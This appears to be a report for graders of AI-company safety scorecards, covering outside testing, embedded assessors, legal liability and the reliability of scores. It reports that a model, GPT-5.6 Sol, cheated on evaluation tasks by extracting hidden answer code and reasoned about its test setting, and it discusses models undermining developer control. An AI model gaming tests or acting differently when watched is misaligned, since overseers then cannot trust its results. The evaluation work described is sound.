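Outside checks of AI companies range from a few emails to months of work inside a company's offices. A grader who wants to mark a claim as verified needs to know who made the check, exactly which claim they tested, what they saw and who could edit the result.

### A check that anyone can run

In the White House commitments, companies promised bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws in their models. Some also made commitments to the British government, which wanted clear, public procedures for receiving such reports. In February 2024, a researcher working in a personal capacity tested whether the procedures worked.

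The researcher reviewed each company's process, submitted test reports and gave the company a mark out of 20. The marks covered cybersecurity flaws and flaws in the models, such as ways around their safeguards.

Google and Nvidia scored 20, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12, IBM 5 and Stability AI 1. A company could have earned 17 points just by listing an email address and answering queries. Only Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google DeepMind (which the researcher graded separately) scored higher. The companies knew how to publish a contact address, since the researcher found one for every press office within minutes.

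No company could edit these results. A grader can use them to mark as verified that a company's reporting channel worked in February 2024, but not that the company fixed the reported flaws. The researcher also did not track whether companies paid rewards. The marks are now almost three years old and don't show how the channels work today. The method is easy to repeat, though, and a grader who does so should send each company several reports, because a single email may go unanswered by accident.

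### Testing before release

Most other checks need the company's cooperation. In a pre-release test, for example, the company gives outsiders access to a model the public cannot use yet. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such assessments as a way to validate safety claims. How well they do that depends on their terms, which the Future of Life Institute asked about in the survey for its 2026 AI Safety Index.

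#### Who the testers are

The Future of Life Institute defined independent testers as organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the institute that they had commissioned tests from such organisations, but some of the testers do not fit the definition.

Google DeepMind pays its testers, but said that the payments never depend on their conclusions and that it first checks each tester's independence. OpenAI listed six organisations as having no governance ties to it, but only three of them as also having no financial ties: METR and the American and British government institutes. The other three were Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio. OpenAI also gives testers free credits to use its models, and does not consider the credits a financial incentive. Meta named Scale AI as one of its testers, although Meta had bought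 a 49% stake in the company in 2025.

Payment alone does not make a tester unreliable, since companies also pay their financial auditors. Part-ownership is more serious. Meta owns part of Scale AI, so a grader should not count Scale AI's work for Meta as independent verification.

Counting the outside evaluators a company names can also mislead. OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.5 mentions METR, which had early access to the model but chose not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI said METR had limited capacity and was prioritizing a longer joint project.

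#### What the testers see

OpenAI gave at least one tester a version of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind gave testers, at most, a model with its safety filters turned off. Tests without safeguards show what a model could do if someone got around them. To learn how hard that would be, testers have to leave the safeguards on. A company may need both kinds of test to support a claim that its model is safe to release.

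The published survey includes only two companies' answers about the length of testing. Both reported that the longest continuous access they gave any tester was more than two weeks, and neither chose the options for more than three weeks or more than five weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let testers send more queries than ordinary customers can, up to a cap.

#### Who controls the findings

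The institute also asked companies how they let testers publish. OpenAI selected five different arrangements, so "externally tested" can mean at least five things at that company.

| Arrangement | Who controls the public text | What a grader can mark as verified |
|---|---|---|
| The tester publishes without approval after release | The tester | How the released model behaved in the tests |
| The tester publishes after the company's review | The tester, apart from redactions | The tester's conclusions, with a note on redactions |
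| The company publishes the tester's report after review | The company | That the test took place, if the tester confirms it |
| The company publishes its own summary | The company | That the test took place, if the tester confirms it |
| The findings stay internal | Nobody publishes them | That the test took place, if the tester confirms it |

OpenAI said the first arrangement applies only when testers examine the released model on their own. It sends testers its summaries for fact-checking, and said that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. It did not select the option of promising in advance to reproduce a tester's report in full. Graders should therefore ask about the arrangement with each tester instead of giving one point for outside testing.

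#### A test of GPT-5.6 Sol

For a test in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, another version without some of its safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

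Even a well-documented test can leave the main question open. METR tried to estimate how long a software task could be, in human working time, before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

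METR still judged that the model fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. A grader can mark as verified that METR tested the model and caught it cheating. The threshold claim has weaker support, so the scorecard should record it as METR's judgement, based partly on OpenAI's own data.

#### What a test before release can miss

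Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three limits of testing only the finished model. A dangerous model could cause harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, for example whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it. Finally, models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative. METR, for example, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

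Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument. But the survey supports the first point, since one company told the institute that its outside tests finished after staff were already using the model widely. A grader who gives that company credit for testing before release should not also give it credit for testing before internal use.

### Reviews of safety frameworks and risk reports

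A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, which the main scorecards could not verify. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) sets out options for who could do such a review, what evidence reviewers could see and how much they could publish. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation.

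METR has completed several reviews of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. It judged whether the evidence supported that argument. These reviews come close to checking compliance but are not the same, because a company could skip a step its framework requires and still be right that the risk is low.

An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted report can confirm whether a company's redactions are fair, which ordinary readers cannot do. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR compared the full and public versions and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its review in March.

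For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to change the public report as anticipated in the update. A grader who cites a review like this should state which version of the company's report it covers.

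#### When the reviewer partly disagrees

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows why graders should split a company's conclusion into separate claims. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A scorecard could mark the low-risk claim as supported by an outside review and the threshold question as unresolved, since a single label such as "reviewed by METR" would hide the disagreement.

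METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic publicly described the boost AI gave its research as significant but below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording gave readers less reason for concern than the private report did, though it was not clearly false.

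In a companion assessment, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and identify where redactions mattered, but readers cannot check its reasoning. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

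#### The same review at several companies

A scorecard compares companies, so the most useful outside checks cover several at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. All four assessments cover 16 February to 16 March 2026, which makes them easier to compare than tests from different times. A grader should not apply any of them to later models.

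### Levels of assurance

In a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Brundage and colleagues propose four audit levels, called AI Assurance Levels, that can be used to label these differences. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of one system. Level 2 adds broader access to the company itself and is the researchers' near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 4 involves continuous checks.

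METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol fits level 1, because it covered one model and relied on material that OpenAI chose to provide. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was closer to level 2. According to Brinsa, it ran from 12 August to 29 October and included internal training metrics and conversations with researchers. But it covered one subject, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself, so it would have struggled to detect false records.

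These placements are approximate because neither check was designed to meet one of the levels. They still help readers of a scorecard distinguish a short test of one model from a long examination of a company. A grader should assign the level based on the access the auditor had and ignore any level the company claims.

### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months but is employed by someone else. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Each company has since announced its own version.

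Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this kind of access and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools, and the company supplies their equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

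| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" access to internal tools | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
| Length | Ongoing | Pilots, including four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
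| Delay | METR published its October assessment a week after its access ended | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has no veto, which is an advantage over a test that needs the company's approval. But METR's November assessment showed that a company can allow an unwelcome conclusion and still remove most of the evidence for it. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish, so a grader should not assume that METR's terms apply to all of them.

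#### The terms at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for Transluce staff to spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will have access to at least one model otherwise limited to OpenAI staff, raw chains of thought, and records of earlier tests. Transluce says this is more access than outside evaluators have generally had, but not comparable to an employee's.

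Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its own report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

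The second restriction matters for anyone grading internal use. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal-only model, the committee would learn about it but the public would not. A clean public report would therefore support only claims about released models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need records or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and a grader should treat such a refusal as a gap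 in the evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce explicitly says its access is not at that level. A scorecard could give OpenAI credit for bringing in embedded assessors and record the pledge as only partly kept.

The four assessors also differ in how useful they will be to graders. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, and can set its own priorities for that work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's role close to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its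 independence.

#### Whether embedded assessors are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

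METR's November review is evidence against the claim that the reviewer was captured. In it, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had stayed below the company's own warning threshold, which a captured reviewer would have had little reason to do. But the complaint about authority still stands, because METR can publish a disagreement but cannot make Anthropic change course, and Anthropic decides which requests for evidence to grant.

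Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria do not address friendships or shared offices. A scorecard can list an assessor's funding, ownership and disclosed personal ties next to its findings, so that readers can decide how much each matters.

#### Turning the findings into marks

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This would suit scorecards well. At OpenAI, Apollo plans to test four claims:

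- training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim can have its own entry on a scorecard, and Apollo will report which questions it could not assess. The pilots were only beginning in early December 2026, so a grader could mark the agreements' existence as verified, but not any of the four claims.

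### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

The six signatories of the White House Accord of September 2026 promised outside auditors or evaluators but set no date. On 3 December, they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The White House now lists SpaceX among the six because SpaceX owns xAI.

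The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by that date. A company that doesn't hold the meeting by then has therefore missed a target rather than broken a clear promise, as it would by having no auditor on 1 January.

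Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The published deadlines also leave several questions open:

- which models and which internal practices the auditor will examine;
- what access the auditor will have, and whether the company can refuse requests;
- whether the auditor will publish anything, and who can edit it.

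It is also unclear whether existing arrangements will count toward the Accord. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling its Accord commitments. But the December wording calls for a company to "hire" an auditor, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. Transluce's pilot also covers only one set of internal tests, which is narrower than monitoring model safety in general.

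In January, a grader will be able to mark a company as having an auditor if both the company and the auditor confirm it. That is worth recording, but it will not show that the company's controls work. The auditor would have to examine the controls and publish a conclusion to show that. If the auditor reports only to the company's board, the public evidence about the controls will still come from the company itself.

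### Legal liability for false statements

Laws in California and New York make some false statements by AI companies illegal, which gives the companies a reason to be accurate even when no outsider has checked their claims.

The California law SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part.

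The law prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and can also seek a penalty if a company does not follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will let the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

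The California ban seems to apply to more than official documents, so it may cover the answers that companies gave the Future of Life Institute in 2026 about how fully they had implemented their frameworks. Those answers deserve somewhat more weight than they would have a year earlier, because a company that lies now risks an investigation in which the state could obtain internal records. Employees who know the truth also have legal protection if they report a serious danger.

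But liability does not verify a claim, since nobody has to examine the evidence before the company makes it. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, and a vague statement is harder to prove false than a precise one. The law therefore adds some credibility to a claim like "we completed this test before release" but almost none to "we take security seriously."

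Which law a false claim might break also depends on its subject. A false statement about catastrophic risk could breach SB 53, but the same rule would not cover a false statement about labelling AI-generated images, although other laws, such as those on consumer protection, may apply. A scorecard can add a note such as "self-report; false statement could breach SB 53" without treating the claim as externally checked.

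A complaint against OpenAI shows how hard these claims can be to settle. In February 2026, Fortune reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as having high cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

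OpenAI later gave the Future of Life Institute a similar account of the risk, writing that high cyber capability could become dangerous inside the company when combined with abilities such as long-range autonomy. The two sides disagree mainly about what the framework requires, so testing the model alone would not settle the dispute. That would take a compliance reviewer with access to OpenAI's records, or a ruling under SB 53. Without either, a grader should record OpenAI's compliance on this point as disputed and quote the sentence of the framework that the two sides read differently.

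## Adding up the marks and testing whether the grade is reliable

Most scorecard readers see one number or letter for each company. To produce it, a grader must decide how much each item counts, and sometimes whose judgement to use. Small changes in these decisions can reorder companies with similar scores, so readers need to know how much the total depends on these decisions.

### Equal items or an expert panel

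The White House study gives a company one point for each of the 30 yes-or-no items it passes, and the company's score is the share of items passed. Wang and colleagues published every decision, so a reader who dislikes this rule can try another.

For example, a reader might prefer to give the eight commitments equal weight, regardless of how many items each was split into. OpenAI passed every item under four commitments and between 67% and 75% of the items under the other four, so its score would rise from 83.3% to 85.0%. Apple's would fall from 13.3% to 11.2%. These changes are small, but equal weighting could reorder companies whose scores are closer together.

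The AI Safety Index reaches its total in three steps:

1. Each reviewer reads the evidence and gives every company one letter grade for a whole domain. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and they grade only the domains that match their expertise.
2. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.
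3. It then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

The only fixed weights are in the third step, where each domain counts for one-sixth of the overall grade. Information sharing, with ten indicators, therefore counts as much as safety frameworks, with four. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each safety framework indicator would make up 4.2% of the overall grade and each information sharing indicator 1.7%. But they don't have to, and the seven reviewers on the Summer 2026 panel may have used seven different sets of weights.

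The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes domain results only as letters, so outsiders can't tell how much credit an unverified claim earned. In its written results, for instance, the institute attributes the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba each received for safety frameworks largely to Chinese regulation, but it also mentions the companies' dedicated safety teams and credit for signing commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic." Readers can't tell how much each factor contributed.

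There is still a good case for expert judgement. Some items matter much more than others, and equal weighting gives joining a consortium the same credit as testing a model for dangerous abilities. Experts can also consider related evidence together. The panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company. A yes-or-no item on the policy would have given Meta the point however it treated its critics.

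The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent. It gives reviewers a written scale for each domain. A C for governance, for example, means "basic accountability mechanisms" that are unclear or that the company applies inconsistently. Reviewers can still apply the scale differently. The institute could show how much their grades differ, without naming them, if it published the lowest, middle and highest grade that each company received in each domain.

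### What the letters hide

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition and 2.28 in the Summer 2026 edition. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a drop of only 0.03 points lowered the company's grade from C+ to C. The Summer 2026 grade is a C in the summary tables, but the same score is listed as a C+ in the text of the results.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Change in letter |
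|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down one step |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up one step |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Down one step |
| Alibaba | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | None |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down two steps |
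| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down two steps |

Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far as OpenAI's, but its letter grade stayed the same. Z.ai and OpenAI each dropped one letter step, although Z.ai's score fell eight times as far as OpenAI's.

Five of the nine companies in the summer edition were within 0.05 points of a cut-off, so small changes in their marks could have changed their letter grades. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, OpenAI's score would be the average of 42 grades. Raising one of those grades from C to C+ would add 0.3/42, or about 0.007 points, so about three such changes would have restored its C+. In practice, each grade counted for more because not every reviewer graded every domain.

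The domain letters lose even more information. Replacing each of OpenAI's six letters with the lowest score that earns it gives an average of 2.10, 0.18 below its published total. A reader who reweights the domains from their letters could therefore be wrong by several times the 0.03 that OpenAI lost.

OpenAI's overall score changed little because larger changes in individual areas nearly cancelled out. Its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, while its grades for current harms and for existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) each rose by one step. Some of the movement may be due to changes in the grading. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. A fall of 0.03 is too small to treat as evidence that the company's conduct got worse.

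### How often two scorers agree

Percentages can also exaggerate small differences. In the White House study, OpenAI led Anthropic by 3.3 percentage points because of a single item. If the scorers had decided one item differently, the two companies would have tied, so their ranking depends on how consistently the scorers applied their rules.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The two scorers disagreed on an average of about seven items per company, while the scores of OpenAI and Anthropic differ by one item. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

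An agreement rate of 75.6% sounds high, but two people who scored yes-or-no items at random would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement that scorers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. About 53% of the final decisions in the White House study were passes. Two scorers who each passed 53% of items at random would both pass about 28% and both fail about 22%, so they would agree on 50.2%. The observed agreement was 75.6%, so the estimated kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51.

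Wang and colleagues call their raw percentage agreement "substantial," but their kappa is moderate on a common scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

The kappa of 0.51 is an estimate because it uses the final scores. An exact calculation needs the share of items that each scorer passed before the discussion. Those figures could not raise kappa to 0.61, however. The scorers disagreed on 24.4% of decisions, so their pass rates cannot have differed by more than 24.4 percentage points, and the most favourable pair of rates within that limit gives a kappa of 0.54.

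The Foundation Model Transparency Index did better, with 89.4% agreement in 2025. Company responses later raised the average score by 9.71 points to 40.69, so the scorers had originally passed about 31% of items. At that rate, chance agreement is about 57% and kappa is roughly 0.75. One likely reason for the difference is that Wan and colleagues wrote their own items and could make them precise, while the White House study had to use the government's wording.

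A high kappa does not show that the scores are right, because both scorers can follow the same bad rule or accept the same false claim. If kappa is low, another team using the same rules would probably reach different scores.

### Why ratings of the same companies disagree

Investors have long faced a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the ratings rise and fall exactly together. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

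The researchers obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as labour practices and product safety. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same category in different ways, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
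| Scope | One agency covers a category, such as lobbying, that another leaves out | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies disagree about how much a category matters | 6% |

Under a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. Graders of AI companies may therefore gain more from arguing about what counts as evidence than from adjusting the weights. The exact shares may not apply to AI scorecards, because these cover far fewer companies and some deliberately measure different things.

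Part of the disagreement over measurement came from a halo effect, in which an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, even after the researchers accounted for which company and category the agency was rating. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, because one reviewer may grade the same company in several domains. Reviewers could reduce the risk by grading all the companies in one domain before starting the next.

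Ratings can still be useful when agencies disagree. Berg and colleagues found that agencies rarely gave a company opposite assessments, although the spread made it hard to tell leaders from average performers. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that noisy ratings still contain useful information, especially about the relationship between ratings and stock returns. They oppose making agencies adopt one standard method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

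### The same companies on two AI scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index both appeared in December 2025 and have seven companies in common. The table shows how those seven rank on each index.

| Company | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 6 |
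| Meta | 5 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 7 |
| xAI | 7 | 4 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.71, though this figure is very rough because they share only seven companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the top three in both. The rankings differ most on xAI, which is last of the seven for transparency but fourth for safety.

Some of the differences arise because the scorecards measure different things. DeepSeek gained transparency points for releasing its model's weights and disclosing the hardware and time it used for training. These disclosures did little to raise its safety grade, and it received an F for safety frameworks because it had not published one. The scorecards also differ in which companies they grade. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs have the three highest transparency scores, but the AI Safety Index does not grade them.

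The entries on risk thresholds look more like a disagreement over measurement. Wan and colleagues list xAI among the companies that disclose no risk thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with a safety framework that contains numerical ones. Timing may be the reason, since xAI's framework is dated 20 August 2025, after Wan and colleagues had compiled their company reports in May and June. A reader who finds such a conflict should check the dates before deciding that a grader made a mistake.

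The safety ranks also make xAI's position look more secure than it was. Its score of 1.17 was only 0.19 above Alibaba's, so the four companies from fourth to seventh place were almost level. In the Summer 2026 edition, xAI was behind both Meta and Alibaba.

### The grader's own interests

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concern the institute's own activities or goals. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an open letter the institute organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies can do so safely.

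The Future of Life Institute argues that an endorsement matters because it publicly commits a company to restraint, especially if the company's leaders sign. It also publishes each company's result on this indicator. Z.ai was the only company whose leadership had signed, through its chief executive, Peng Zhang. Z.ai still received a D for information sharing, so the endorsement did not dominate its grade.

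The objection is that the indicator rewards agreement with a policy. A company could test its models carefully, publish the results and still think a ban is a bad idea. Signing also reveals very little about a company's own practices, which makes it an odd item in a domain about how openly companies share information.

The endorsement's possible effect is small, but it could change a grade near a cut-off. If the ten indicators counted equally, moving one from an F to an A would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Reviewers may have given the endorsement much less weight or ignored it, but their grades are confidential, so readers cannot check. The simplest solution is to treat endorsements like survey participation and publish them without counting them in the grade.

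Panel members can have interests too. The institute selected reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator concerns companies' engagement with such regulation. This does not make her grades wrong, and people with no views on AI policy would probably know too little to grade companies on it. But readers should be able to see whether the results change when any one reviewer's grades are left out.

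University researchers have interests too. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page of their paper. They state that the team had finalised all the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Their timeline places the final scoring in a stage that ran from September to December, which makes the assurance harder to check than an exact date would have.

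The tools that graders use can raise a similar question. The Transparency Index team built a search agent on Anthropic's Claude to look for information about six companies, including Anthropic. Team members searched separately and reviewed everything the agent found, so there is little reason to suspect that it favoured Anthropic. A grader could avoid the question by using a tool from a company not on the scorecard. The White House study did this with Perplexity, although Wang and colleagues chose it because it found the most relevant new documents.

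### Checks to run before publishing

Before publishing, a grader should rescore every company without the items that depend on unverified claims. In the White House study, anyone can check the seven items on public reporting by seeing whether a company's report covers each subject. On those items alone, OpenAI scores 71.4% instead of 83.3%, and Apple scores 14.3% instead of 13.3%. The shorter test covers much less, but it shows how much of a company's lead depends on practices that outsiders cannot see.

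A panel can do the same by grading each domain twice, once with all the evidence and once without the claims that nobody has checked. The institute could publish both averages and still keep each reviewer's grades confidential. The difference between the averages would show how much the unverified claims affected the grade.

Several other checks need only a spreadsheet:

- Recalculate the totals with equal weight for each item, and then for each commitment or domain.
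- Settle every disputed decision against the company, and then in its favour. In the White House study, this would give the average company a range of about 24 percentage points, far more than the 3.3 between OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Remove one reviewer at a time and see whether any letter changes.
- Remove the indicators in which the grader has an interest.
- Ask someone who did not do the scoring to recount the totals and compare every letter with its cut-off. This would have caught the two different letters for OpenAI's 2.28.

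The grader should publish the numerical scores beside the letters, along with the results of these checks. If a reasonable change to the method reverses the order of two companies, the scorecard should show them as tied.

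## How companies change their disclosures and promises when graded

Once a scorecard is published, the companies on it know what earns marks. They can publish more, publish only what flatters them, stop taking part, or rewrite the promises that graders check. Graders producing a second edition therefore have to separate changes in the companies from changes in the scorecard.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

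The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the best evidence of how companies respond to grading, because it has scored some of the same companies three times. In October 2023, its team searched the public documents of ten companies, scored them on 100 indicators and let them contest the results. The average score was 37 out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in May 2024, kept the same indicators but required companies to file reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58.

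In those reports, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this new information earned about half of their points. Some companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training, while others only clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. According to Wan and colleagues, companies also set up internal processes for answering the index. This is good evidence that grading can lead companies to disclose more. But the reports also gave companies an easier way to earn points than in 2023, so the 21-point rise overstates how much their ordinary publishing improved.

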